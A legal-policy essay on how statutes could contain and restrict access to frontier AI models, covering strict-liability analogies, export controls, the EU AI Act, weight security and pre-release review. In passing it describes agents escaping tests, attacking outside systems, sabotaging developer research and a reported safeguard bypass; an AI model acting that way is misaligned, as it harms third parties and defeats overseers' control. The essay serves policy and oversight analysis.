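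*Read v Lyons* (1947) shows the limit of that rule. Norah Read was inspecting work at a munitions factory in 1942 when a shell exploded and injured her. She did not allege negligence, so she needed the strict liability in *Rylands*, and she lost because nothing had escaped from the factory. The shell was as dangerous to her as it would have been to someone on the road outside. Later judges narrowed the rule further, and it no longer covers personal injury, but it still requires an escape.

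If an AI statute adopted that requirement, the theft of a copy of the weights would probably count as an escape. An agent that damages a stranger's server is a harder case, because the weights may stay in the developer's building while the agent sends out only commands. A model that sabotages its own developer's research would be like the shell that injured Read, since it does harm without leaving the premises.

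Under the Animals Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is strictly liable for any damage it does, even if it has not escaped its cage, subject to a few defenses. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and its adults are likely to do severe damage unless restrained. A tiger meets this test even if it has never hurt anyone.

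For other species, such as dogs and horses, liability depends on the individual animal. A characteristic that the species normally lacks, or shows only in particular circumstances, must make the damage likely to happen or likely to be severe if it does, and the keeper must know about that characteristic. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), several horses took fright, broke out of a properly fenced field and ran into a car. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the keepers were liable because horses are dangerous in this way when they panic.

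A drafter could use the same structure for AI models. Holders of models above a compute threshold would have to restrain them, regardless of what anyone knew about a particular model. A smaller model would come under the duty once its holder knew that it had a dangerous ability, even if the model never left the holder's premises. To keep holders from avoiding tests, the drafter should add "or would have known after carrying out the tests this law requires".

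The Animals Act also makes a keeper who loses an animal responsible for it until somebody else becomes its keeper. A keeper is anyone who owns the animal or has it in their possession. If the same rule applied to stolen weights, it would bind the thief, who has a copy, without releasing the developer, who still owns the model. But unlike an escaped animal, stolen weights can be in many places at once, and the developer cannot recapture every copy. Its remaining duties would have to be ones it can still perform, such as reporting the theft and helping to trace the copies.

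### Five boundaries

Lawmakers and regulators have used or proposed five boundaries for AI. Copying, remote action and further training cause different problems for each one.

| Boundary | If someone copies the model | If an agent acts remotely | If the developer improves the model in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | The copy leaves, and nothing is missing | The weights stay inside while commands reach other sites | The building passes the same inspection with a more dangerous model in it |
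| National border | The copy can cross in minutes without passing customs | The harm crosses, but the model does not | Nothing crosses |
| Person receiving the technology | Each new holder may pass it on, and a thief won't apply for a license | The agent may carry requests from people nobody has checked | People approved for the old version get the new one |
| Placing on the market | Theft is not a sale by the developer | An unreleased model can attack outsiders | The law must say whether the new version is a new product |
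| Testing or use | A thief can put a test version to use | The agent may leave the test without anyone deciding to release it | Staff may already be using a model that is still in testing |

A facility is the easiest boundary to inspect, and like the containment levels for biological laboratories, it works best when the danger has to pass through a point that can be guarded. It suits duties to prevent theft, since a thief must reach a machine that holds the weights, either in person or over a network. It is much less useful when the model changes. Suppose a regulator approves a data center in March for a model that cannot find serious software flaws, and the developer then trains the model for six more weeks. In May the locks, guards and computers are the same, but the regulator has never assessed the model they protect. An approval for a site should therefore name the version of the model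 and lapse after a set amount of further training.

### The border and the passport

The US government first tried to control the export of model weights in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licenses to export unpublished weights from models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, and did not enforce it in the meantime (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). The rule treated the weights as the export, so it did not cover people who only sent questions to a hosted model.

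The department went further in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cyber defense partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before it could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter also threatened civil and criminal penalties.

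The term "foreign person" covers Anthropic's employees on work visas, but not citizens or permanent residents. Although the order was about foreigners, it cut off Americans too. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable. On June 30 he wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access to Fable resumed the next day, but Mythos remained limited to approved organizations.

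#### The legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a license. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips to particular buyers in China. Extending one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that the letter asserted this risk, but Anthropic said the letter gave no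 specific details. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern a factual basis, but the law firm found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to control access by all foreigners.

It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If a French engineer reads controlled chip designs in Boston, the law treats the designs as exported to France. But a person who uses Fable sees only its answers, never its weights or code. Commerce said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it also treated remote use of cloud software as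 outside export control. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the department's website in June 2026.

The House also seemed to think the department lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter.

The government's best argument is that foreign users could distill some of the model's skills from its answers. *Harvard Law Review* finds this unconvincing because engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that the government could instead treat a dangerous answer, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as controlled technology itself. That would target the danger much more precisely than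 a ban on access. But the letter named the models, not any kind of answer, so the department would have struggled to defend it on that ground.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after the department lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress had meanwhile asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

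#### Whether the boundary matched the danger

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the bypass revealed only minor software flaws, and that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws. Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the comparison is right, restricting access at the border could contain little, because the ability was already available abroad.

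Even if the bypass was serious, nationality was a poor way to separate dangerous users from safe ones. An American criminal in Boston could have used the bypass without a license, while a Canadian hospital's security staff would have needed one. The order, read literally, probably also covered an American who logged in from Paris, since it applied to any destination worldwide. A foreign intelligence service could have worked through an American front company. It might also have reached the model through an automated tool, since a company's agents and internal software can pass on requests from people who never log in, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out.

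CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that overly strict export controls cut the revenue American companies need to develop their next products and push buyers toward foreign ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, though they think the United States can regulate it better at home. The order lasted only 18 days, which is too short to test either claim.

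The order shows that a government can stop the use of a hosted model within hours if it has jurisdiction over the developer. Drafters who want a government to have that power should grant it explicitly, with a test for danger and an appeal procedure, instead of relying on a broad reading of export law. Mayer Brown suggests a narrower fix, which is for the Commerce Department to publish the technical features that concern it so that every developer could tell which models might be restricted.

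### Models that never go on sale

The EU's AI Act ties its duties for general-purpose models to "placing on the market". The European Commission explains this as first supplying a model in the EU in the course of commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's guidelines cover models that people download, reach through a cloud service or use in a chatbot, according to the law firm BCLP.

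A developer that keeps a model to itself may still have duties under the act, in at least three situations:

- The developer builds the model into its own product and sells the product in the EU. The act treats the model as being on the market, even though customers cannot obtain it separately.
- Employees use a powerful model for internal work. There is an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the exception is not available for models with systemic risk, the category that includes the most capable ones.
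- The unreleased model is a new version of one already on the market. The Commission considers that a model's life starts with its large pretraining run and continues through later development and use, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains. A developer that keeps improving the same base model may therefore owe duties for versions that it has not released.

The lifecycle approach suits models that developers improve in place, but it depends on someone having put the original model on the market. If a developer starts again with a new pretraining run and releases nothing, its duties are much less certain. Recital 97, part of the act's introduction, provides that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk, but also, in the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, that the definition should not cover models used before release "for the sole purpose of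 research, development and prototyping". Recitals help courts interpret the act but are not binding. Article 2(8), which is binding, also excludes research, testing and development before release.

The lawyer Zhang Ying argues in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) ("When unreleased AI models come into the law's view") that these definitions leave a gap. The act defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market, so a company that releases nothing may not be a provider. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) considers four readings of the act's scope that would include internal use, and tests them against the research exceptions. One difficulty for the wider readings is that the duties on systemic risk apply to models, but the act mentions a company putting only an AI *system*, not a general-purpose *model*, into service for its own use.

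The research exception is especially hard to apply because AI developers increasingly use unreleased models to do AI research. A developer could argue that a model writing code for its successor is being used solely for research and development. A regulator could reply that the model is doing the work of an employee, and that nobody is researching the model itself. The act does not clearly support either view.

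The question of where and when the duty applies became practical after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that, according to OpenAI's report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role, and warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that this incident was reportable under the act, but that future ones may not be.

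The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October Euronews reported that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that legal experts disagreed about whether the EU AI Act applied. The companies' answers may show how many unreleased models they use and for what, but the requests do not decide whether the act applies.

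California avoids much of this argument. SB 53 can cover a developer from the start of training, whether or not it ever sells the model. As in Illinois, a large developer's safety framework must address the risks of internal use, and the developer must send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state, normally every three months. It must also review its risk assessments before deciding to use a model extensively in its own work.

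But SB 53 still doesn't require a developer to publish a report on a model's risks and how it assessed them until it releases the model. The internal summaries can also arrive late. If employees start using a model on February 5 and the next summary is due on April 30, the state may hear nothing for 84 days, during which the developer could train a much more capable version. Duties of restraint should instead start when training begins, with a new check before the model first gets tools or a connection to other computers. They should end only when the holder has destroyed every copy it controls, because a stolen model is no less dangerous if its developer has stopped selling it.

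### When a test becomes real

Lawmakers have good reason to regulate testing less strictly than use, since developers have to provoke dangerous behavior to study it. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes testing from its shutdown duty, and the EU act excludes testing done before release.

The EU exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to gather data. If an agent breaks out of a simulated network and attacks a real company, that probably doesn't meet the definition, because nobody intended to test it there. The developer could then argue that the episode was still a laboratory test and so falls under the exclusion.

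A drafter can avoid this by making the exception depend on what the model can reach and not on what the developer calls the activity:

> The duties on use start to apply to a test as soon as the model can send data to any computer outside the developer's control, whether or not the developer knew of the connection.

Under this text, a developer loses the exception through a badly configured network even if it did not mean to release anything. This rule is strict, but an inspector can check network settings and records more easily than a developer's intentions. The law could reduce the penalty for a developer that finds and reports the mistake quickly. Like *Rylands*, the clause depends on an escape, so duties that protect the developer's own staff and systems would need to apply during tests as well.

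The clause does not affect access duties. A test version is as useful to a thief as a finished one, and sometimes more useful, because developers often test models with their safeguards switched off.

### After the weights are public

A containment duty requires someone who can disconnect the model. For a hosted model, that is the developer. Once the developer publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them decides what their own copy can reach, and the developer cannot monitor, correct or stop those copies.

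Even the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, is easy to copy. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 810 gigabytes. They fit on one ordinary hard drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer them in 108 minutes. To enforce an order to delete them, authorities would have to find every drive that holds a copy, in every country, and would still have to rely on the holders to tell the truth about backups.

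Weights can also become public without the developer intending it. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded and shared them.

American export law can make this problem worse because it generally does not cover published software. The weights rule of January 2025 also exempted published weights, so a developer would have needed a license to send a copy of a model kept on guarded servers to a foreign partner, but not to release the same model to everyone. The exemption has a reasonable purpose, since it protects the free exchange of information, and controlling something that everyone already has achieves little. But it also means that publishing a model, which ends all control over it, can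 exempt it from the law.

The law could require a developer to offer a model as a hosted service for six months before publishing its weights, so that problems appear while the developer can still switch the model off. It could also require experts to test the model before publication by removing its refusals and training it further, as downloaders will be able to do. Either measure could miss a danger that emerges only when someone invents a better harness two years later.

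Delaying the publication of a model's weights also delays its benefits. Outside researchers can examine open weights in ways that a hosted service does not allow, and customers who run their own copies do not depend on a company that may have to cut off their access, as Anthropic did on June 12. For models without dangerous abilities, those benefits are a good reason not to restrict publication. For models with such abilities, the drafter must consider that a mistaken publication, unlike a mistaken delay, is permanent.

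### Using places to enforce the duty

One reply is that officials can still locate the chips, data centers, stored weights and employees behind an AI system, even if capability determines whether the duty applies. British law already takes a similar approach to dangerous animals. Under the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976, anyone who wants to keep a listed species privately needs a license from the local council. The species triggers the duty, but the license specifies where the animal will normally live, and the council can inspect those premises and seize an unlicensed animal.

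The same combination should work fairly well while a developer is training a large model. A run that uses thousands of chips for weeks is hard to hide from the company that owns the building or supplies the electricity. A regulator could require large data centers to record who is training what, and send inspectors if a covered developer has not reported a run. This method works less well for smaller models and distillation, which leave less evidence.

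Officials would find it much harder to trace a copy that someone is only running. Holding the Llama model's 810 gigabytes of weights takes at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up about 203 gigabytes and fit on three chips. Running the model takes some extra memory, but the equipment could still fit in an office cupboard. Inspectors visiting data centers would not find it there, and a rule requiring registration of every group of three chips would cover a great many universities and ordinary businesses.

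Governments can often reach people and money more easily than machines. Anthropic obeyed the June order at once because it is an American company whose executives could face prosecution. The EU gains similar leverage over foreign developers by requiring most of them to appoint a representative in the EU before they put a general-purpose model on the market there. This helps with companies that want European customers, but not with a developer that has no staff, assets or sales in the EU, or with someone who steals a model.

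Companies can also separate these locations on purpose. A developer in one country can rent chips in a second and keep its weights in a third, while its agents act in all of them. The Remote Access Security Act is partly a response to Chinese companies that use foreign data centers to rent advanced American chips they cannot buy. If an agent running on chips rented abroad attacks a hospital in Frankfurt, German law applies, and German police can examine the hospital's computers. But to switch the agent off, they would need help from the country where the chips are or from the company that rents them out.

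## Drafting duties on who may use or obtain the system

Authorities can seldom recover copied weights, so an access duty has to prevent harm mostly before any copying happens. Its requirements should depend on whom the drafter wants to keep out. Thieves and disloyal employees want the weights, while customers want to use a model that stays on the developer's computers. The wider public gets whatever the developer chooses to release.

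### Keeping the weights from thieves and insiders

Nuclear law describes a hypothetical attacker that a site must be able to defeat. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research organization RAND, similarly defines five security levels for AI by the strongest attacker that a developer at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Roughly what the attacker brings |
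|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

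RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to get there.

A legislator could require developers to stop an SL3 attacker and leave the method to them. A regulator could test compliance by hiring ten professionals for a few months to attempt a mock theft, which would cost about $1 million. This approach fails at SL5 because no regulator will spend $1 billion on such a test. For the highest levels, regulators would have to check for particular precautions instead.

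The levels are also based on attackers' headcount and budget, and AI agents are making skilled hacking cheaper. An attacker with $10,000 and a capable model may soon be able to do what took ten professionals in 2024. A statute that copied the table would go out of date, so the regulator should update the description of the attacker every year or so.

#### Three existing duties

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act uses a standard, requiring the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 mentions accidental leaks, unauthorized releases and theft, but neither the article nor the recital specifies how strong an attacker the provider must stop.

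A theft would not by itself prove a breach, because adequate protection can still fail. The European Commission can also act without a theft. If every employee could copy the weights from a shared server, the protection would almost certainly be inadequate. It is harder to judge a developer at SL3 that loses its weights to a foreign intelligence agency. The developer could argue that no company can reasonably be asked to withstand an attack by a state. The Commission could reply that a model able to attack power grids attracts such attackers. A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, could depend on who is right.

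The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail on what "adequate" means. Under its security commitment, a developer that signs the Code must write down a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It must then adopt measures that meet the goal. The Code lists many, such as a registry of every device that holds the weights, strong encryption, and background checks on people who could access the weights. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

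The third draft of the Code set a minimum of SL3 or an equivalent. In the final text, each developer defines its own goal, so a weak goal is easier to defend. A developer that set no goal, or left its weights unencrypted without an equivalent safeguard, would depart from the Code. That is not an offense in itself, because signing is voluntary, but the developer would have to show in some other way that its protection was adequate.

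The Code also excuses a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But a model can be worse than the open one at mathematics and better at hacking, and its developer has an incentive to compare them only on mathematics.

Under the planning duty in California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders, and must then do what it has described. Suppose one developer promises to review its list of authorized employees every three months, while another promises "industry-standard protection". If neither reviews its list for a year, only the first, which made the better promise, has clearly broken the law.

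Developers can also change their promises. In May 2025, days before it announced stronger protections for its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic revised its safety policy to narrow the group of insiders whom those protections had to stop. SB 53, which became law later, would allow a large developer to make the same change if it published the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this kind of law as a way to learn. Companies design and disclose their own practices, government bodies verify their claims, and legislators get better evidence for later rules. California still has to settle questions such as how detailed the frameworks must be. But SB 53 is a poor way to gather evidence about theft, because it treats unauthorized access to the weights as a reportable incident only if the access results in death or injury. A spy who copies the weights and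 keeps quiet may never appear in the state's records. A drafter should remove that condition and require companies to report any suspected theft.

#### Limiting the number of people

Some fixed rules would be worth having whatever standard surrounds them. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a 0.1% chance each year of stealing them or of letting a thief use their account. If these chances are independent, then for *N* people:

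> chance of at least one theft in a year = 1 − 0.999^*N*

If each person with access independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal or compromised, the chance that at least one of them is would be about 63% with 1,000 people and about 5% with 50. If two people must approve every copy, at least two of the 50 would have to be disloyal or compromised, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. The real risks will be higher, since a spy will concentrate on the 50 who remain, and one employee may trick another into approving a copy. Even so, few precautions are so easy to take. The count should include any AI agent that holds a password. Otherwise, a developer could replace 950 employees with 950 agents and claim to have solved the problem.

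Congress could make a general duty more definite without writing the precautions into a statute. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), from Representative Gottheimer's office, announced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the National Security Agency (NSA) write a security playbook for AI. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, the playbook would cover the protection of weights, insider threats, control of network access and measures against espionage. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a separate House bill would have the Government Accountability Office audit how well companies protect weights. A statute could presume that a developer's protection is inadequate if it falls short of the latest NSA playbook, unless the developer shows that its own method works as well.

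This part of AI law may also be the easiest to pass. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts weight security among the measures with support in both parties. He thinks some of those measures might win 70 or more votes in the Senate, where overriding a presidential veto takes 67; the House would need 290. Wiblin also thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, though he doesn't point to a particular theft.

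### Deciding which customers get which functions

Developers cannot vet millions of customers the way the select agent program vets laboratory staff, so they have to use cruder methods, such as checking customers' identities, sorting them into tiers, and limiting what the model will do for each tier.

OpenAI used tiered access when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It had classified Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its risk policy. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. Selected organizations received the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and customers of Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services were due to get it within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026),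 and the company plans to relax the cyber safeguards for more customers through a program called Daybreak.

This is a reasonable model for a law because it restricts the dangerous function and leaves the rest of the product on sale, whereas the June export order on Mythos and Fable cut off every customer. But OpenAI chose the tiers, decides who enters them and can abolish them at any time. A statute would first have to take the decision about which functions are dangerous away from the seller, perhaps by letting a regulator publish a list. A developer can look in its logs for "finding unknown flaws in software that the customer does not own", but not for "advanced cyber requests", at least without a definition.

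The statute would also need criteria for deciding who gets access. If OpenAI rejects a small security company and admits its larger competitor, the small company currently has no right to a reason. A law could require a decision within ten working days, written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal to the regulator. It should also cover cloud companies that resell the model, because a criminal who fails OpenAI's checks will otherwise try a reseller.

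Customers who are granted access need duties of their own. Suppose a security company with 400 employees gets the highest tier of access and connects the model to its internal software. All 400 employees can now use the model, and so can any AI agent that works through the same software. The statute could require the company to keep a list of the people and programs it lets in, and could revoke its access if it doesn't. OpenAI can impose the same terms by contract, but it may hesitate to cut off a customer that pays millions of dollars a year.

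Identity checks offer limited protection because they don't reveal what a customer intends to do. People can also get around them by dividing a suspicious purchase or request among several buyers or accounts. Since 2006, US law has required buyers of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, to show identification and sign a logbook, and has limited each buyer to 3.6 grams a day. Methamphetamine makers responded by sending groups of people from shop to shop to buy small amounts. Someone planning a cyberattack could similarly divide the work into harmless-looking requests and spread them across several accounts or developers. Developers could catch more of this if they were free to tell each other about suspicious customers, so drafters should expressly allow it and protect the privacy of customers who turn out to be innocent.

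Defenders have a good reason to object to these limits. A hospital's security staff need to find the flaws in its software before a criminal does, and a filter cannot easily tell their requests from a criminal's. Suppose customers send 10 million security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block 950 malicious requests and 99,990 legitimate ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocked would be legitimate.

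This is an argument for tiers and against a uniform ban. If the hospital's staff can get approval quickly, the filter no longer blocks their work, and the developer can make it stricter for everyone else. The objection still applies to small organizations that never apply for approval or have nobody to fill in the forms. A legislator could help them by letting approved security companies work on their behalf. The objection also applies if a freely available model has the same abilities, because the limits then slow down only the people who obey them.

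### Reviewing a model before release

The main decision about public access is whether the developer may release the model at all. Federal policy currently leaves that to the developer. According to the consulting firm ML Strategies, an executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers to give government agencies access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before a wider release. Classified tests of cyber ability determine which models are covered. The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory license or approval.

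The order also set up a clearinghouse to find, confirm and repair software flaws. If agencies use their 30 days to look for flaws with the new model, defenders can start fixing them before the public gets access to it, even if no one has the power to block the release.

But a developer that expects an unfavorable result can decline to take part, and one that wants to comply may not know whether its model is covered, because the tests are secret. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration was restricting models in an "ad hoc and unpredictable" way, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They cited the Anthropic order and the limits OpenAI had placed on its GPT-5.6 model after talks with officials. They warned that customers who fear sudden disruptions may switch to Chinese models, and they asked for a statutory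 framework. By then, the administration had met its deadline for the voluntary framework but had not disclosed its contents.

The American AI Security Act would make review compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on November 10. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing the model or deploying it after a substantial modification. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

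Under that last provision, how many models are fully reviewed before release depends on staffing. Suppose five developers each release four models and make ten substantial modifications each year. That is 70 reviews, and if each takes 60 days, the NSA will have about 11 or 12 in progress at any time. If it has enough specialists for only five, many models will reach the public before their reviews are finished. American merger law has a similar waiting period of 30 days, but if officials ask for more information, the period pauses until the companies supply it. The AI bill needs a comparable rule, or a developer could use up the 60 days by answering questions slowly.

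The choice of reviewer is also debatable. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The NSA has both, and would have full access to the models, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. But the NSA also hacks foreign computers, so it might value the abilities it is supposed to help contain. It has also lost dangerous tools before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA, and criminals soon used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A drafter could require the NSA to test models on the developer's premises and forbid it to keep a copy or use the model in its own operations.

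The order and the bill both focus on release or deployment, so their reach may depend heavily on whether "deployment" includes a developer's own use. Amodei's November outline, as Common Dreams describes it, would also require a risk assessment before a developer trains an advanced model or uses it internally. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

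#### What a license would add

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, promising oversight of the "most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", according to Targeted News Service. He had argued for compulsory oversight throughout the autumn. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring all AI companies to have them. In October he said the profit motive and competition between companies make voluntary safeguards insufficient, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

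A monitor can only watch and report, whereas a licensing requirement means that the developer needs permission and can lose it. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer can release a system if the government doesn't respond, while most licensing rules would make it wait for approval. If the MONITOR Act requires a license for release, its effect will depend on what the license covers. A company's license provides little information about its next model, and a model's license may be out of date after six more weeks of training.

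Earlier proposals made different choices. In 2023, Senator Blumenthal's office published a framework that would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent body. To register, they would have had to maintain risk management, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. A December 2024 Senate bill would have set cybersecurity standards for developers and banned the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill expired when that Congress ended.

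Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which is still a framework and not a bill, goes further. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would decide whether any AI company valued at $1 billion or more may do business, while a new federal body would issue charters to smaller ones. Charters would last ten years, which is far too long for them to be judgments about particular models, so limits on access would depend mostly on the separate requirement of federal approval before high-risk systems are released. The framework doesn't define "AI company".

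Critics of licensing argue that it protects the companies that already have licenses. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established businesses often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Fixed compliance costs alone can keep smaller competitors out. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million spends 20%.

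Exempting small developers would spare them the burden without removing the danger, since a thief will prefer the least protected copy. It would be better to lower their costs, for example by publicly funding the required tests or letting small developers keep their weights in a shared secure facility. Jayapal's framework reverses the usual problem by putting the heavier procedure on the largest companies. But asking Congress to approve companies one at a time invites favoritism. American states once chartered banks this way, and complaints about corruption helped persuade many of them to adopt general rules from the 1830s onward.

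### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

Unlike a duty to prevent theft, a ban on publishing weights may restrict speech, and an American developer could challenge it under the First Amendment.

The best-known case began when Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program and the State Department told him he needed an export license. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of three federal appeals judges ruled for him by two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. It also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that the licensing system lacked firm deadlines and proper court review. The full court then withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Because the decision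 was withdrawn, no court has to follow it, though lawyers can still use its reasoning.

Later courts accepted that code can be speech but did not conclude that anyone may publish any program. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Under the test in that case, the government must have a substantial interest and must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

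Weights are probably easier to regulate than source code, because people don't read weights to learn what a developer thinks, as they can with code. Researchers can fairly reply that they study weights to learn how models work and that sharing them is part of publishing the research. A court that accepted this might still uphold a ban on publishing the weights of models that tests show can help build weapons. It would be more skeptical of a ban covering every model above a compute threshold, since many of those models would be harmless. A ban on articles about how to train such a model would face a much stricter test.

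Procedure could matter as much as the scope of the ban. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system that required a state board's approval before anyone could show a film. The Court held that the censor must decide within a short fixed period and go to court to justify any ban. The American AI Security Act lets a developer proceed after a missed deadline. This rule weakens the review, but it would help the bill survive in court if judges treat weights as speech. A legislator could more safely make developers of hosted models wait, because mistakes there are reversible and the speech argument is weaker.

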